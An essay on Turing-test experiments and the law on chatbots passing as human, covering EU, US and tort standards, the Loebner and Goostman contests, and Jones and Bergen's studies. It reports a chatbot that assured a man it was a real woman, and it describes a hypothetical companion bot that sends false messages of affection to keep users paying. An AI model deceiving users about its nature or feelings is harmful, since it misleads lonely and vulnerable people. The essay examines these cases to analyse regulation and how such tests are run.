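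Credulity is harder to apply than the other items on the list. A trader can usually tell that a product will attract old people, but not which people will believe a chatbot is human. In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, neither age nor experience with chatbots predicted which judges would be wrong. If the credulous group can be identified only by seeing who was fooled, it is hard to call it "clearly identifiable" in advance. The exception may therefore protect people with dementia better than people who are merely too trusting.

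### The AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems so that people who interact with them know they are dealing with an AI. The duty doesn't apply if this is obvious in context to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that amendments that came into force on 27 July delayed other parts of the Act but didn't roll back anything that already applied. Akin Gump's *Guidelines on Transparency Obligations Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that systems that generate synthetic content had a short extension, until 2 December.

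The European Commission (2026) reads the word "obvious" narrowly in its non-binding guidelines. A company should first work out who is likely to use the system, including people it didn't have in mind, and then ask what an average member of that audience would notice. The exception applies only where there is "almost no doubt left". If the system is open to a public that includes children, old people or others for whom its nature is less obvious, the company can't rely on the exception. A coding assistant sold only to professional programmers qualifies, but a help-desk chatbot whose replies might seem to come from a human does not.

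The guidelines start from the average person but in effect protect many people who are below average, probably because complying costs companies little. If the FTC finds an advertisement deceptive, the company may have to abandon a whole campaign, as Charles of the Ritz had to abandon a name. A company that owes its users a notice only has to add one sentence, so it makes sense to require the notice even when few people need it.

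Under the guidelines, one prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough, but companion apps and services for vulnerable people are likely to need periodic reminders. A system must also disclose that it is an AI when a user asks, or when the conversation suggests the user is confused about it. This rule would have applied to a chatbot like Billie, which repeatedly assured Thongbue Wongbandue that it was a real woman.

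Article 5 of the Act deals with a more serious wrong. It bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the 2026 amendments kept it while adding two others to Article 5. A company can break the rule unintentionally, because the distortion need only be an effect of the system. The rule sets no minimum number of victims. But its list of vulnerabilities is shorter than the consumer directive's and omits credulity. Loneliness would count only if a court treated it as part of someone's social situation.

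### California and New York

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires a clear notice that a companion chatbot isn't human if "a reasonable person" talking to it would be misled into thinking it was. The law firm ZwillGen compares this to rules in Colorado, Utah, Maine and the EU. But the EU requires companies to give notice unless the chatbot's nature is obvious, while California requires it only if a reasonable person would be misled. A chatbot that leaves people slightly unsure could therefore need a notice in the EU but not in California.

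SB 243 gives extra protection to users the operator knows are children. The operator must tell them that they are talking to an AI and remind them at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, so a child who chats for two hours every evening might never see a reminder. The law has no similar rule for old people or those with cognitive decline, so Wongbandue would have had to rely on the reasonable-person test. He might still have won, since a reasonable person could also have believed a chatbot that claimed to be real and gave a street address.

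New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires the operator to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must do this at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues. Because every user is told, nobody has to work out how many deceived people are too many or what a reasonable person would think. But millions of people who already know that the app is a chatbot will read the notice too, and many will learn to ignore it, which the European Commission calls "banner blindness".

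Neither law covers every chatbot. SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service, so it would not require a notice for a bot like Emma, though the AI Act normally would.

Under SB 243, anyone who suffers an actual injury because an operator broke the law can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### Taking the victim as found

Under tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries, a wrongdoer takes the victim as he finds him. In *Vosburg v. Putney* (1891), a Wisconsin schoolboy lightly kicked a classmate's shin. The classmate had an earlier injury there and lost the use of his leg. A healthy boy would hardly have noticed the kick, but the kicker was responsible for all the harm.

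This rule determines how much a wrongdoer must pay, and it applies only after someone has proved a wrong. The families suing OpenAI must still prove that ChatGPT was defective or that the company was careless, and that this caused the deaths. If they do, OpenAI can't avoid liability by arguing that a less vulnerable user would have been unharmed.

In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1965), English judges considered a separate question, whether a company is careless if it ignores a vulnerable minority. Workmen had dug a trench and laid a long-handled tool across the pavement as a barrier. It was adequate for people who could see, but a blind man tripped over it and lost his hearing. The judges held that blindness, which affected about one person in 500, was common enough for the workmen to expect a blind person to come along, and that protecting him would have been easy. One in 500 is far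 below the 10 or 15 per cent in the advertising cases, but the injury was severe and a better barrier would have cost very little.

### A bot that fools 5 per cent of its users

Suppose a company sells subscriptions to Nora, a companion chatbot with a photograph of a woman and no notice that it is software. Of its 100,000 users, 5,000 think Nora is a person, and this affects their decision to pay. The 10,000 users over 75 include 4,000 of those fooled, so the error rate is 40 per cent in that age group and about 1 per cent among everyone else.

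| Standard | Whose belief counts | Likely result for Nora |
|---|---|---|
| *Charles of the Ritz* | Anyone's, including the credulous | Deceptive |
| FTC 1983, all users together | A significant minority of reasonable consumers | Doubtful at 5 per cent |
| FTC 1983, if the company aims at the over-75s | A reasonable member of that group | Deceptive |
| EU consumer directive | The average consumer, or the average member of a foreseeable vulnerable group | Uncertain |
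| AI Act, Article 50 | An average member of the whole likely audience | Notice required |
| AI Act, Article 5 | A person whose age, disability or situation the system exploits | Banned only if significant harm is likely |
| California's SB 243 | A reasonable person | Arguable |
| New York's companion law | Nobody's | Notice required |
| Negligence, following *Haley* | Anyone the company should expect to meet | Liable if it carelessly caused an injury |

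The outcome under the European directive is uncertain even for the over-75s. Sixty per cent of them are not fooled by Nora, so a judge could decide that the average member of the group isn't either. An American court, however, would surely consider the other 40 per cent a significant minority. The company could also argue that the practice doesn't affect "only" the vulnerable group, because a thousand younger users made the same mistake.

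Small changes to the example would alter several results. If Nora claims to be human on the company's instructions, the FTC will presume that it is reasonable for users to believe the claim, and the company will have a much weaker case in California. The share of users deceived also depends on the period measured. If each user had an independent 5 per cent chance of making the mistake every month, about 46 per cent would make it at least once in a year, and a survey taken on a single day would miss most of them.

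It seems right that these standards lead to different answers, since they have different consequences. Five per cent of people being deceived may be too few to justify banning a product, but it is plenty to justify a notice that Nora is a chatbot.

### Whether a notice helps someone who already knows

That sentence can correct a user's belief that Nora is human, and experiments suggest that such a correction changes what people do. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) studied more than 6,200 customers of a financial company who received sales calls. Telling customers at the start that the caller was a chatbot cut purchases by almost 80 per cent. The drop is good evidence that a chatbot's identity is material in the FTC's sense. Disclosure may also have led some customers to turn down loans that would have suited them.

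A notice telling people that they are dealing with an AI has much less effect on their other beliefs. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some saw a label attributing the message to an AI, some saw a label attributing it to a human expert, and some saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the message was about equally persuasive in all three groups.

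Believing that a partner is a chatbot may not change how people feel after a conversation, either. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) asked 98 people to talk about their emotions or about facts with a partner they believed to be either a chatbot or a person. The partner was always a person. Talking about emotions helped people just as much when they thought they were confiding in a chatbot. Each participant had only a single conversation, so the study is weak evidence about someone who has spent a year with a companion app. The result does fit the story of Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew that ELIZA was a program.

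Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that compulsory reminders could hurt some users. A lonely woman may confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person who might judge her or gossip. A reminder gives her no new information and may make her feel more alone. This worry is plausible, but it is inferred from related research. To test it, researchers would have to give reminders to a random half of an app's long-term users and follow both groups for months.

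A notice that corrects a specific falsehood would be more useful to someone who knows that Nora is software and still believes that she loves him. A court may be unable to settle whether Nora can love anyone. But if the program sends "I've been thinking about you all day" after doing nothing between his messages, the company's records can show that the message is false. If such messages persuade him to renew his subscription, the FTC's ordinary rules against deception could apply, even though he has read "I am an AI" every morning.

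## What it shows when ordinary judges are fooled in a few minutes

Most Turing tests held so far have used ordinary judges and lasted only a few minutes. Machines did well in several, and each success started an argument about whether the machine was good or the test was easy. The answer depends a lot on details missing from the headlines, such as what the judges could ask and whether they had to choose between the machine and a human.

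### The first Loebner contest

In November 1991, the Computer Museum in Boston hosted what the organisers billed as the first real Turing test. Robert Epstein, who later wrote to "Ivana", organised it for the new Loebner Prize. Shieber, who was a referee that day, gives a critical account of the event in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

The organisers recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement, picking people with "no special expertise in computer science". They expected every program to fail an unrestricted test, so they limited each conversation to a single topic and required the judges to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". Faulty equipment then left two of the four human foils unable to take part, and the organisers cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to seven to suit the press.

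Each judge ranked the eight remaining players from least to most human and drew a line between the machines and the people. The six programs received 60 verdicts, 8 of them "human", a fooling rate of about 13 per cent. But five of those eight went to one program, by Joseph Weintraub, which therefore fooled half the judges. Three judges also took a human, Cynthia Clay, for a machine (Epstein counted two). She had chosen to talk about Shakespeare, and at least one judge thought no human could know so much about him.

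Weintraub's chosen topic was "whimsical conversation". Shieber admired this as a way round the rules, because nonsense that would count as failure in a conversation about burgundy is acceptable in a whimsical one. Much of the program's output repeated the judges' own words with the pronouns swapped, as ELIZA had done 25 years earlier. When Shieber asked how he would expose his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see if it came back. The rules forbade that, but Epstein eventually used more or less the same test on Ivana.

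The scoring also helped the programs a little. The judges knew that at least two players were human, and after the breakdown exactly two were. A judge who followed the instructions and took Clay for a machine therefore had to call a program human to reach two. Epstein replied that this could have forced only two mistakes, but that is a quarter of all the times a judge took a program for a human.

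Shieber compares Weintraub's trick to an older program, PARRY, which played a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read its conversations couldn't tell it from real patients, who also change the subject and give answers that don't fit the question. Joseph Weizenbaum responded with a parody in which a typewriter connected to nothing was a "model" of a patient who never answers.

### Eugene Goostman

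In June 2014, a program called Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine at an event held at the Royal Society in London. According to the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), 30 judges each held five pairs of side-by-side, five-minute conversations, one with a machine and one with a human. Goostman convinced ten of the judges (33 per cent) that it was human.

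The persona excused the program's flaws, much as Weintraub's whimsy did. A foreign child can make grammatical mistakes, not know things and tell silly jokes without seeming less human. Goostman's creator, Vladimir Veselov, said the boy could claim to know anything, while his age made it reasonable that he didn't know everything.

*Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) reproduces one of the ten successful games. The judge asked Goostman how heavy it was. It answered that its grandfather had taught it not to give out such information, and asked where the judge was from. The judge, an expert on robotics who knew how such programs talk, decided that Goostman was human. The judge also decided that the real human was human. The score sheet allowed this, although the organisers had said that one player in each pair was a machine.

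This was a three-party test without a forced choice. Judges could mark each player as human, machine or "unsure", and Warwick and Shah, who organised the event, count "unsure" about a machine as a point for the machine. At the same event, a fault kept another chatbot, Cleverbot, silent for a whole conversation, and the judge marked it "unsure". Warwick and Shah accept that a machine could in theory pass by saying nothing.

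Thirty judges is also a very small sample. If every judge had the same chance of being fooled, a result of ten out of 30 would be compatible with a true fooling rate from about 19 to 51 per cent. If one fewer judge had been fooled, Goostman would have scored exactly 30 per cent, enough to pass under Warwick and Shah's rule ("30 % or more") but not under the university's ("more than 30%").

### How a forecast became a pass mark

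The 30 per cent figure comes from Turing's forecast for around the year 2000. A machine that fooled judges three times in ten would fulfil that forecast, but saying that it had passed a test is a further claim.

People took that step gradually. In 1994 Shieber paraphrased the forecast as saying that computers would "pass the Turing test at a reasonably sophisticated level", although Turing did not mention passing in that sentence. By 2014 the University of Reading was presenting 30 per cent as the rule and calling Goostman's score a milestone "set by Alan Turing". Two days later, Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) repeated the rule along with some of the critics' complaints.

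Warwick and Shah concede that Turing's sentence reads more like a prediction than a pass mark. They still defend the pass mark, arguing that this is the only place where Turing gave parameters for the test and a clear hurdle for the machine. But a pass mark doesn't have to be a number. Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, counts the results of the man who imitates a woman as part of the scoring. To use that rule, organisers have to run a second set of games with men and women, which takes much more work than adopting a percentage.

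Judged only by the 30 per cent rule, Weintraub's program passed easily in 1991. He advertised it as the first to pass the Turing test until Daniel Dennett, who headed the prize committee, threatened to sue. Kevin Warwick pointed out that earlier contests restricted the topics, while his 2014 event didn't. This was true of the 1991 contest and is a good reason to prefer his, but it doesn't make 30 per cent a better threshold.

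### Two minutes with a stranger

The largest test of this kind was an online game that AI21 Labs released in 2023. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people played it in the first month. In each game, a player chatted with one partner for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. Players guessed right in 68 per cent of games, which Jannai and colleagues compare to Turing's 70 per cent.

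The resemblance is partly an accident, because the 68 per cent is an average of two results. Players were right 73 per cent of the time when their partner was a person and 60 per cent when it was a bot. If AI21 had put bots into more of the games, the overall figure would have fallen towards 60 even if players judged just as well.

The separate figures for bots and people are more useful. Bots passed for human in 40 per cent of their games, which would comfortably pass under the 30 per cent rule. But people passed for human in 73 per cent of theirs, so players could tell the difference fairly often. If a judge in a three-party test assessed the bot and the person separately at these rates, and tossed a coin whenever both verdicts were the same, the judge would pick the real human about two times in three.

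The conditions favoured the bots. Messages were limited to 100 characters, players had 20 seconds to write each one, and a typical chat had four or five messages from each side. AI21 gave its bots names, jobs, local news and a typing delay, and told some of them to leave if they took offence. Many of the humans pretended to be bots for fun, often starting with "As an AI language model". People trying to prove they were human would probably have done better than 73 per cent. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes the game as primarily a measure of "short-horizon deceivability", which seems fair.

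The game was large enough to be good evidence of which clues mislead people. Players who commented on spelling identified only 54.7 per cent of bots, because AI21 had told some bots to make mistakes. Players caught even fewer of the bots that used vulgar language, 52.1 per cent. The popular chatbots of 2023 were polite and spelled correctly, so it was reasonable to expect the same of any chatbot, and the bots' designers took advantage of that expectation.

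### From two players to three

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen also began with two-party tests. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) describes one with 500 participants and a five-minute limit. The test used a single hidden player so that the result wouldn't depend on how human a second one seemed. GPT-4, playing a persona, passed for human 54 per cent of the time.

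Fifty per cent has no special meaning in a two-party test, although the title relies on 54 per cent being close to it. In an earlier two-party study by the same researchers, the best version of GPT-4 passed for human in 49.7 per cent of games, while real people did so in 66 per cent, as Wellyanto and colleagues point out.

Jones and Bergen then ran the three-party study released as a preprint in 2025 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. The 284 students and online workers each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human compared with a chatbot. Judges talked to the human and the chatbot at once on a split screen for up to five minutes. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages.

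Some of the machines had a persona prompt, an instruction to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt in a preliminary study of five prompts and seven models. The 15-minute results in the last column come from a later study with 205 other online workers, in which GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had retired the older model.

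| Machine | Students, 5 min | Online workers, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Online workers, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 22% | – |

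The figures are fooling rates. Students were better than online workers at spotting every machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could use what they had in common with the human in the test, such as knowing where people eat lunch on campus. But the students still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student more than two-thirds of the time.

In the longer study every one of the 396 games ran for the full fifteen minutes, with a median of 22 messages in each conversation. Judges still picked the two modern models more often than the humans. (LLaMa had fooled 65 per cent of online workers in five minutes, so the extra time may have helped a little, but a drop of that size could easily be chance.)

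The result may not be limited to English or to Americans. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model also passed a three-party test held in Finnish in May 2026. Of the roughly 66 participants, 83 per cent used language models at least once a month.

### Why 50 per cent is the benchmark

Judges who can't tell the machine from the human will be wrong half the time, so Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its fooling rate wasn't significantly below 50 per cent.

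This rule is flawed because failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose a machine wins two games out of ten. That isn't significantly below 50 per cent at the usual 5 per cent level, because a fair coin tossed ten times gives two heads or fewer about 5.5 per cent of the time. The machine would therefore pass, and the fewer games the experimenter ran, the easier passing would be.

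LLaMa's result among the students is similarly uncertain. It won 49 of 108 games, so its true win rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 55 per cent. The experiment was too small to rule out that the students could spot it 64 per cent of the time. LLaMa's result in the 15-minute study is more convincing. It won 84 of 151 games, so its true win rate is probably between 48 and 63 per cent, and judges are unlikely to have been much better than chance.

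GPT-4.5 with a persona avoids the problem because its fooling rate was significantly above 50 per cent in both groups, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the lack of a difference. GPT-5's rate of 59 per cent is borderline, because it only just reached significance after a correction for testing several machines.

### ELIZA as a check on the judges

A machine would also score about 50 per cent if bored judges clicked at random. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this, because it too would then have won about half its games. It won 23 per cent, so at least some of the judges were paying attention.

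Carelessness can't explain GPT-4.5's score of 73 per cent. Suppose attentive judges always spot ELIZA and the others guess at random. ELIZA's 23 per cent would then mean that 46 per cent of verdicts were guesses. If the same was true of the games with GPT-4.5, guesses would account for 23 of its 73 percentage points. The other 50 would come from the attentive 54 per cent, who would have judged GPT-4.5 to be the human about 93 per cent of the time. Random guessing pulls a score towards 50 per cent, so if there was more of it, GPT-4.5 must have fooled the attentive judges even more often.

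ELIZA is a fairly easy check, though. Catching a program from the 1960s shows that judges can notice a large difference, but they might still miss a small one. The versions without a persona are a harder test, and judges picked the human over that version of GPT-4.5 in 64 per cent of games.

### A coached machine against uncoached people

The persona prompt roughly doubled GPT-4.5's fooling rate, which makes some people suspect a trick. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, and that a language model without any would fail by saying it was an AI. They add that developers could train the same behaviour into a model, so that it would no longer need the prompt.

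This is right about the machine's abilities. The judges met a system that could keep up a character, and it doesn't matter to someone who has been misled whether the character came from a prompt. But the prompt shows that the models needed help from someone who knew what would work. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to "figure out what it would take".

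Jones and Bergen are less convincing when they go on to argue that superficial tricks can make a machine fail but can't be enough to make it succeed, since it has to seem more human than a real person judged alongside it. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The reason they gave most often for their verdicts was the way a player wrote. If judges go by style, a machine can beat a real person by writing in a style that seems more human.

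The comparison was also a little unfair to the people. Jones and Bergen had picked the machine's character because it did well in earlier tests, while the foils only had to be themselves and got no extra pay for being convincing. Jones and Bergen say that people might have matched the model if they too had instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. So the 73 per cent shows that GPT-4.5 was more convincing than people who hadn't prepared, which is how people normally go online, but not that it would beat people who had practised.

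### Marcus's charge of gullibility

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, dismissed the preprint soon after it came out. He called the Turing test "a test of human gullibility, not a test of intelligence". He had said much the same about Goostman in 2014, when he wrote that an untrained judge might fall for it, but that its constant dodging becomes obvious once you know how such programs work. (The robotics expert at the Royal Society knew, and fell for it anyway.)

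Gullibility explains the results of some of these tests better than others. In 1991 the rules stopped judges from asking the questions that would have exposed the programs. In 2014 a judge who was inclined to believe everyone could mark both players as human, which gave the machine a point. Jones and Bergen's judges had to choose which of two players was human, so being too trusting gave them no reason to pick the machine. They went wrong because they had mistaken ideas about how people and machines write.

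Most judges who met GPT-4.5 with its persona made this mistake. Jones and Bergen had each judge meet it only once, so a rate of 73 per cent means that it fooled nearly three quarters of them. If that is gullibility, most people are gullible. Marcus might well accept this, since his complaint is about human beings in general, but nobody can use his argument to dismiss the result as the mistake of a few foolish judges.

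Marcus also claims that without the persona prompt, "ChatGPT straight from the box" lost to ELIZA. That is true only of GPT-4o, and only narrowly. GPT-4o won 27 of its 125 games (21.6 per cent, which the paper gives as 21) and ELIZA won 31 of its 133 (23.3 per cent). That gap is far too small to show a real difference, and the two never played each other. GPT-4.5 without a persona did better than ELIZA, winning 36 per cent of its games. Jones and Bergen found no significant difference between those two in either group alone, but with the groups combined, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3 times in 100.

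"Straight from the box" isn't quite right either, because even the prompt without a persona included recent news, the fact that the model was in a Turing test, and an instruction to convince the judge it was human. Marcus could accurately have said that, with those instructions, two of OpenAI's best-known models did no better or only slightly better than a program from the 1960s.

His other objection is that the bar was "artificially low", because fooling many people briefly doesn't mean "you could fool a trained judge for hours". Jones and Bergen took both the five minutes and the ordinary judges from Turing, so they didn't rig the test, but that doesn't show that Turing's conditions were hard.

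Marcus is right that these experiments don't show whether a chatbot could fool a trained judge. Jones and Bergen acknowledge this, and suggest tests that last for hours, judges who are experts in AI or psychology, rewards for correct answers, and practice with feedback. In their experiments, nobody told the judges after a round whether they had picked the human.

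## Proposals for tests with hours of questioning by expert judges

Long before GPT-4.5, several people had described tests much harder than five minutes of small talk. Some asked for more time, some for better judges and some for tougher questions, and their pass marks varied widely.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

The most detailed rules come from a 2002 bet between the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that one would. The stake is $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *By 2029 no computer*). The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

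*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules that Kurzweil prepared in consultation with Kapor. A committee of three, with one member representing Kurzweil, one representing Kapor and one representing the middle ground, picks three judges and three human foils. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation. Each judge interviews the three foils and one computer by text message, for two hours each. The interviews take eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all, and the computer has to pose as a human for six of them.

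To pass, the computer must do two things:

- **Verdicts:** at least two of the three judges must say that it is human.
- **Ranking:** each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the three foils.

The ranking keeps a computer from passing just because its judges are generous. Judges give a separate verdict on each candidate, so a generous judge could call all four human, much as one of Eugene Goostman's judges accepted both players. A computer that met only generous judges would get the verdicts it needed, but would fail if they also ranked it last. However, the median of three ranks ignores one extreme opinion, so a computer that one judge spotted within minutes and ranked last could still pass if it convinced the other two.

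The rules allow every candidate to invent a life history. They also define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, even externally. Taken literally, this definition might exclude anyone who regularly uses a chatbot, but the committee could reasonably read it as a ban on using one during the test.

Kurzweil's rules don't require the judges to know anything about AI, and let the committee use "its best judgment" in choosing them. The rules also call for at least three trials in each session, but don't specify how many the computer must pass. A computer with an even chance of passing each trial would have about an 88 per cent chance of passing at least one of three, but only about a 13 per cent chance of passing them all. The committee should set the required number before anyone sees the results.

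### Why each man expected to win

Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that our bodies, feelings and surroundings shape everything we think. A computer has no body or senses, so he thought it could not fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it" who asked about human experience. He also doubted that a machine could learn enough by reading, because most of what people know about physical and emotional life is tacit, meaning that they can't fully put it into words.

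Kurzweil thought that written language could represent all human thought, and that no set of simple tricks would let a machine pass a properly designed test. He estimated the brain's capacity at about 20 million billion operations per second and expected ordinary silicon chips to reach that before 2020. Meanwhile, he expected researchers to work out the brain's methods from increasingly detailed scans and copy them.

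Kurzweil replied in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002) that machines would have real or virtual bodies and would learn from conversation as well as books. But he accepted that the test is harder for the machine than for the human foils, who can describe their own lives. The machine has to invent a life and defend it for hours, which most people would do badly. He concluded that a machine would need to be more intelligent than a human to pass the test.

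Neither man foresaw how chatbots would become convincing. Language models learned mainly from human writing, and nobody had to scan a brain to build them. Kapor seems to have underestimated how much people write about their tacit knowledge. A model that can't smell coffee has been trained on thousands of descriptions of it, and that training has been enough for small talk with Jones and Bergen's judges. It might not be enough for the determined judge Kapor had in mind, who would have two hours to ask follow-up questions.

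### Experts on both sides

The forecasting site Metaculus hosts a question with a different set of rules. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) uses these three adjectives in a technical sense:

- **Long:** the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- **Informed:** all the judges and all the foils are experts on contemporary AI and on how it fails.
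- **Adversarial:** the judges do their best to unmask the AI, and the foils do their best to show that they are human.

The expert foils are the most unusual part. When a judge types something bizarre, an ordinary foil may be baffled or annoyed, but an expert foil will see what the judge is looking for and can respond correctly where current AI systems would not. The judges and foils are on the same side, and all of them fail if the AI passes.

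The Metaculus rules also allow media besides text, so a judge could send a photograph and ask what is odd about it. The wager allows only text messages, as people understood them in 2001. But the wager is clearer about time, because it gives each judge two hours with the computer, while the Metaculus wording could be read as letting several judges share the two hours.

### Any question at all

Daniel Dennett's standard is the oldest of the three and includes no numbers. In his 1985 essay "Can Machines Think?", he called the unrestricted test, in which the judge may ask anything one could ask a person, "the only test that is of any theoretical interest at all". Dennett thought people underestimate how hard the test is because they imagine a polite conversation and forget unusual questions. He also warned that "cheapened versions" of the test were everywhere, and that people who relied on them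 would credit machines with too much understanding.

The first Loebner contest, which limited each conversation to one topic and banned trickery, was plainly a weakened version of the Turing test. Jones and Bergen's experiments are harder to classify. Their judges could ask almost anything, but in most games they made small talk. A test with unrestricted questioning can therefore still be easy if the judges don't know how to use their freedom or have no reason to try.

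Dennett returned to this in 2023, when he distinguished "friendly conversation" from "aggressive probing". Rapaport builds on the distinction by describing a credulous judge, who is an ordinary person having a simple chat, and an incredulous judge, who is an AI expert running a sophisticated experiment and can tell the system from a human. No machine could pass with the second judge, because the definition assumes that the judge will identify it. A usable standard has to specify what the judges know and how hard they try, as the Metaculus rules do, without assuming what they will decide.

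### Harsh conditions with lenient scoring

The Metaculus test, in which a panel of experts questions the AI for two hours, is in most ways much stricter than a five-minute test with a student as judge. But an AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20 per cent of the foils. With five foils, half the judges need to rate it as more human than only one of them.

Suppose each judge in such a test names the candidate they think is most likely to be the AI. Judges who couldn't tell the six candidates apart would name the AI one time in six, but under the Metaculus rule it can pass even if half of them name it, three times that rate. In the extreme case, half the judges judge the AI more human than only one of the five foils, and the other half judge it less human than all five, so it wins only one in ten of its comparisons with a human.

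The difference from the wager is easiest to see with a single set of results. Here three judges have ranked a computer and three foils, with 4 as the most human:

| | Computer | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Judge 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Two of the three judges ranked the computer above at least one human, so it passes by the Metaculus rule. It fails by the wager's rule because its median rank equals Ann's but is lower than Ben's and Cara's. It won two of its nine comparisons with a human, or 22 per cent, while ELIZA won 23 per cent of its games in Jones and Bergen's five-minute studies.

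ELIZA would still fail the Metaculus test, since an expert would expose it within a few messages. The lenient pass mark also reasonably allows for the fact that some people come across as less human than others, as Cynthia Clay did at the first Loebner contest. A machine that experts can't reliably place below all the humans is within the human range, even if it isn't typical. But a headline saying that an AI had passed a two-hour test with expert judges could be true even if half the experts had identified it as a machine.

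### The dispute over "the" test

After Jones and Bergen's study appeared in a journal in May 2026, Rao (2026) reported it under the headline *AI has passed the Turing test*. Much of the argument that follows such headlines is about whether there is a single Turing test. Rapaport says there are only various tests that resemble Turing's game, and he thinks it is better to ask whether any system has consistently passed many of them with many judges.

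People had already argued about this on internet forums when the preprint came out in 2025. One forum writer didn't want to say that AI had passed until it did so under something like the Metaculus conditions. This writer had tried the researchers' public website and identified the human in two questions, starting with "Hi, how many words are there in this sentence?" The human correctly said nine, while the AI said eight and repeated the mistake when asked if it was sure.

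Another writer replied that Turing had specified an average interrogator and five minutes, so machines had met his standard, about 25 years later than he predicted. The first writer agreed ("I guess it has!") but still thought the stricter test was a better sign of general intelligence. The first writer conceded too much, because Turing mentioned the five minutes as part of a forecast and did not make them the standard for passing.

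The forum writers also discussed whether judges may set puzzles. One of them wanted to use ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles made of coloured squares, and suggested that a judge limited to text could type out the grids. Turing's paper supports letting judges set puzzles. In one of its specimen exchanges, the judge sets a chess problem and the player gives checkmate after 15 seconds.

Puzzles are fair, then, but they are useful only if people and machines answer them differently. If a third of the foils also fail a puzzle, a wrong answer is weak evidence that the candidate is a machine. Solving a hard puzzle too quickly may even show that the candidate is a machine. Tricks also go out of date. Newer models that reason before answering should have little trouble counting nine words, so a judge who still relied on that question could easily mistake one for a human.

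Anyone who rejects the 2026 result can be accused of demanding a harder test whenever a machine passes the old one. The forum writer who wanted to use puzzles answered that people used to ask computers easier questions because they expected less of them, and that nothing in the test requires the questions to stay easy as computers improve.

A better answer to the accusation of moving the goalposts is that these standards are old. Dennett published his in 1985, Kurzweil and Kapor published theirs in 2002, and the Metaculus question opened in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT. The accusation is fair against someone who would have accepted a five-minute test in 2014 and now insists on 24 hours, but not against someone who has held one of these views all along.

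Kurzweil kept to his standard when it was against his interests. Goostman's success in 2014 gave him an excuse to claim victory, but the Daily Dot quotes him complaining about five-minute conversations, "naïve judges" and "premature announcements". *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims. In *Ray Kurzweil*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he didn't think 15 minutes was enough either, which is the length of the games in which GPT-5 later did well.

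People also keep proposing new standards. In The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026 from David Cox, Adji Bousso Dieng* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" to tell whether AI has reached general intelligence. The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026) calls for a new benchmark. Replacing a test is honest as long as one admits what machines achieved on the old one. There may also be good reasons to do it. A comment on *update to samotsvety agi timelines*, a set of forecasts about advanced AI, points out that experts might still be able to tell an AI from a person long after it had transformed the economy.

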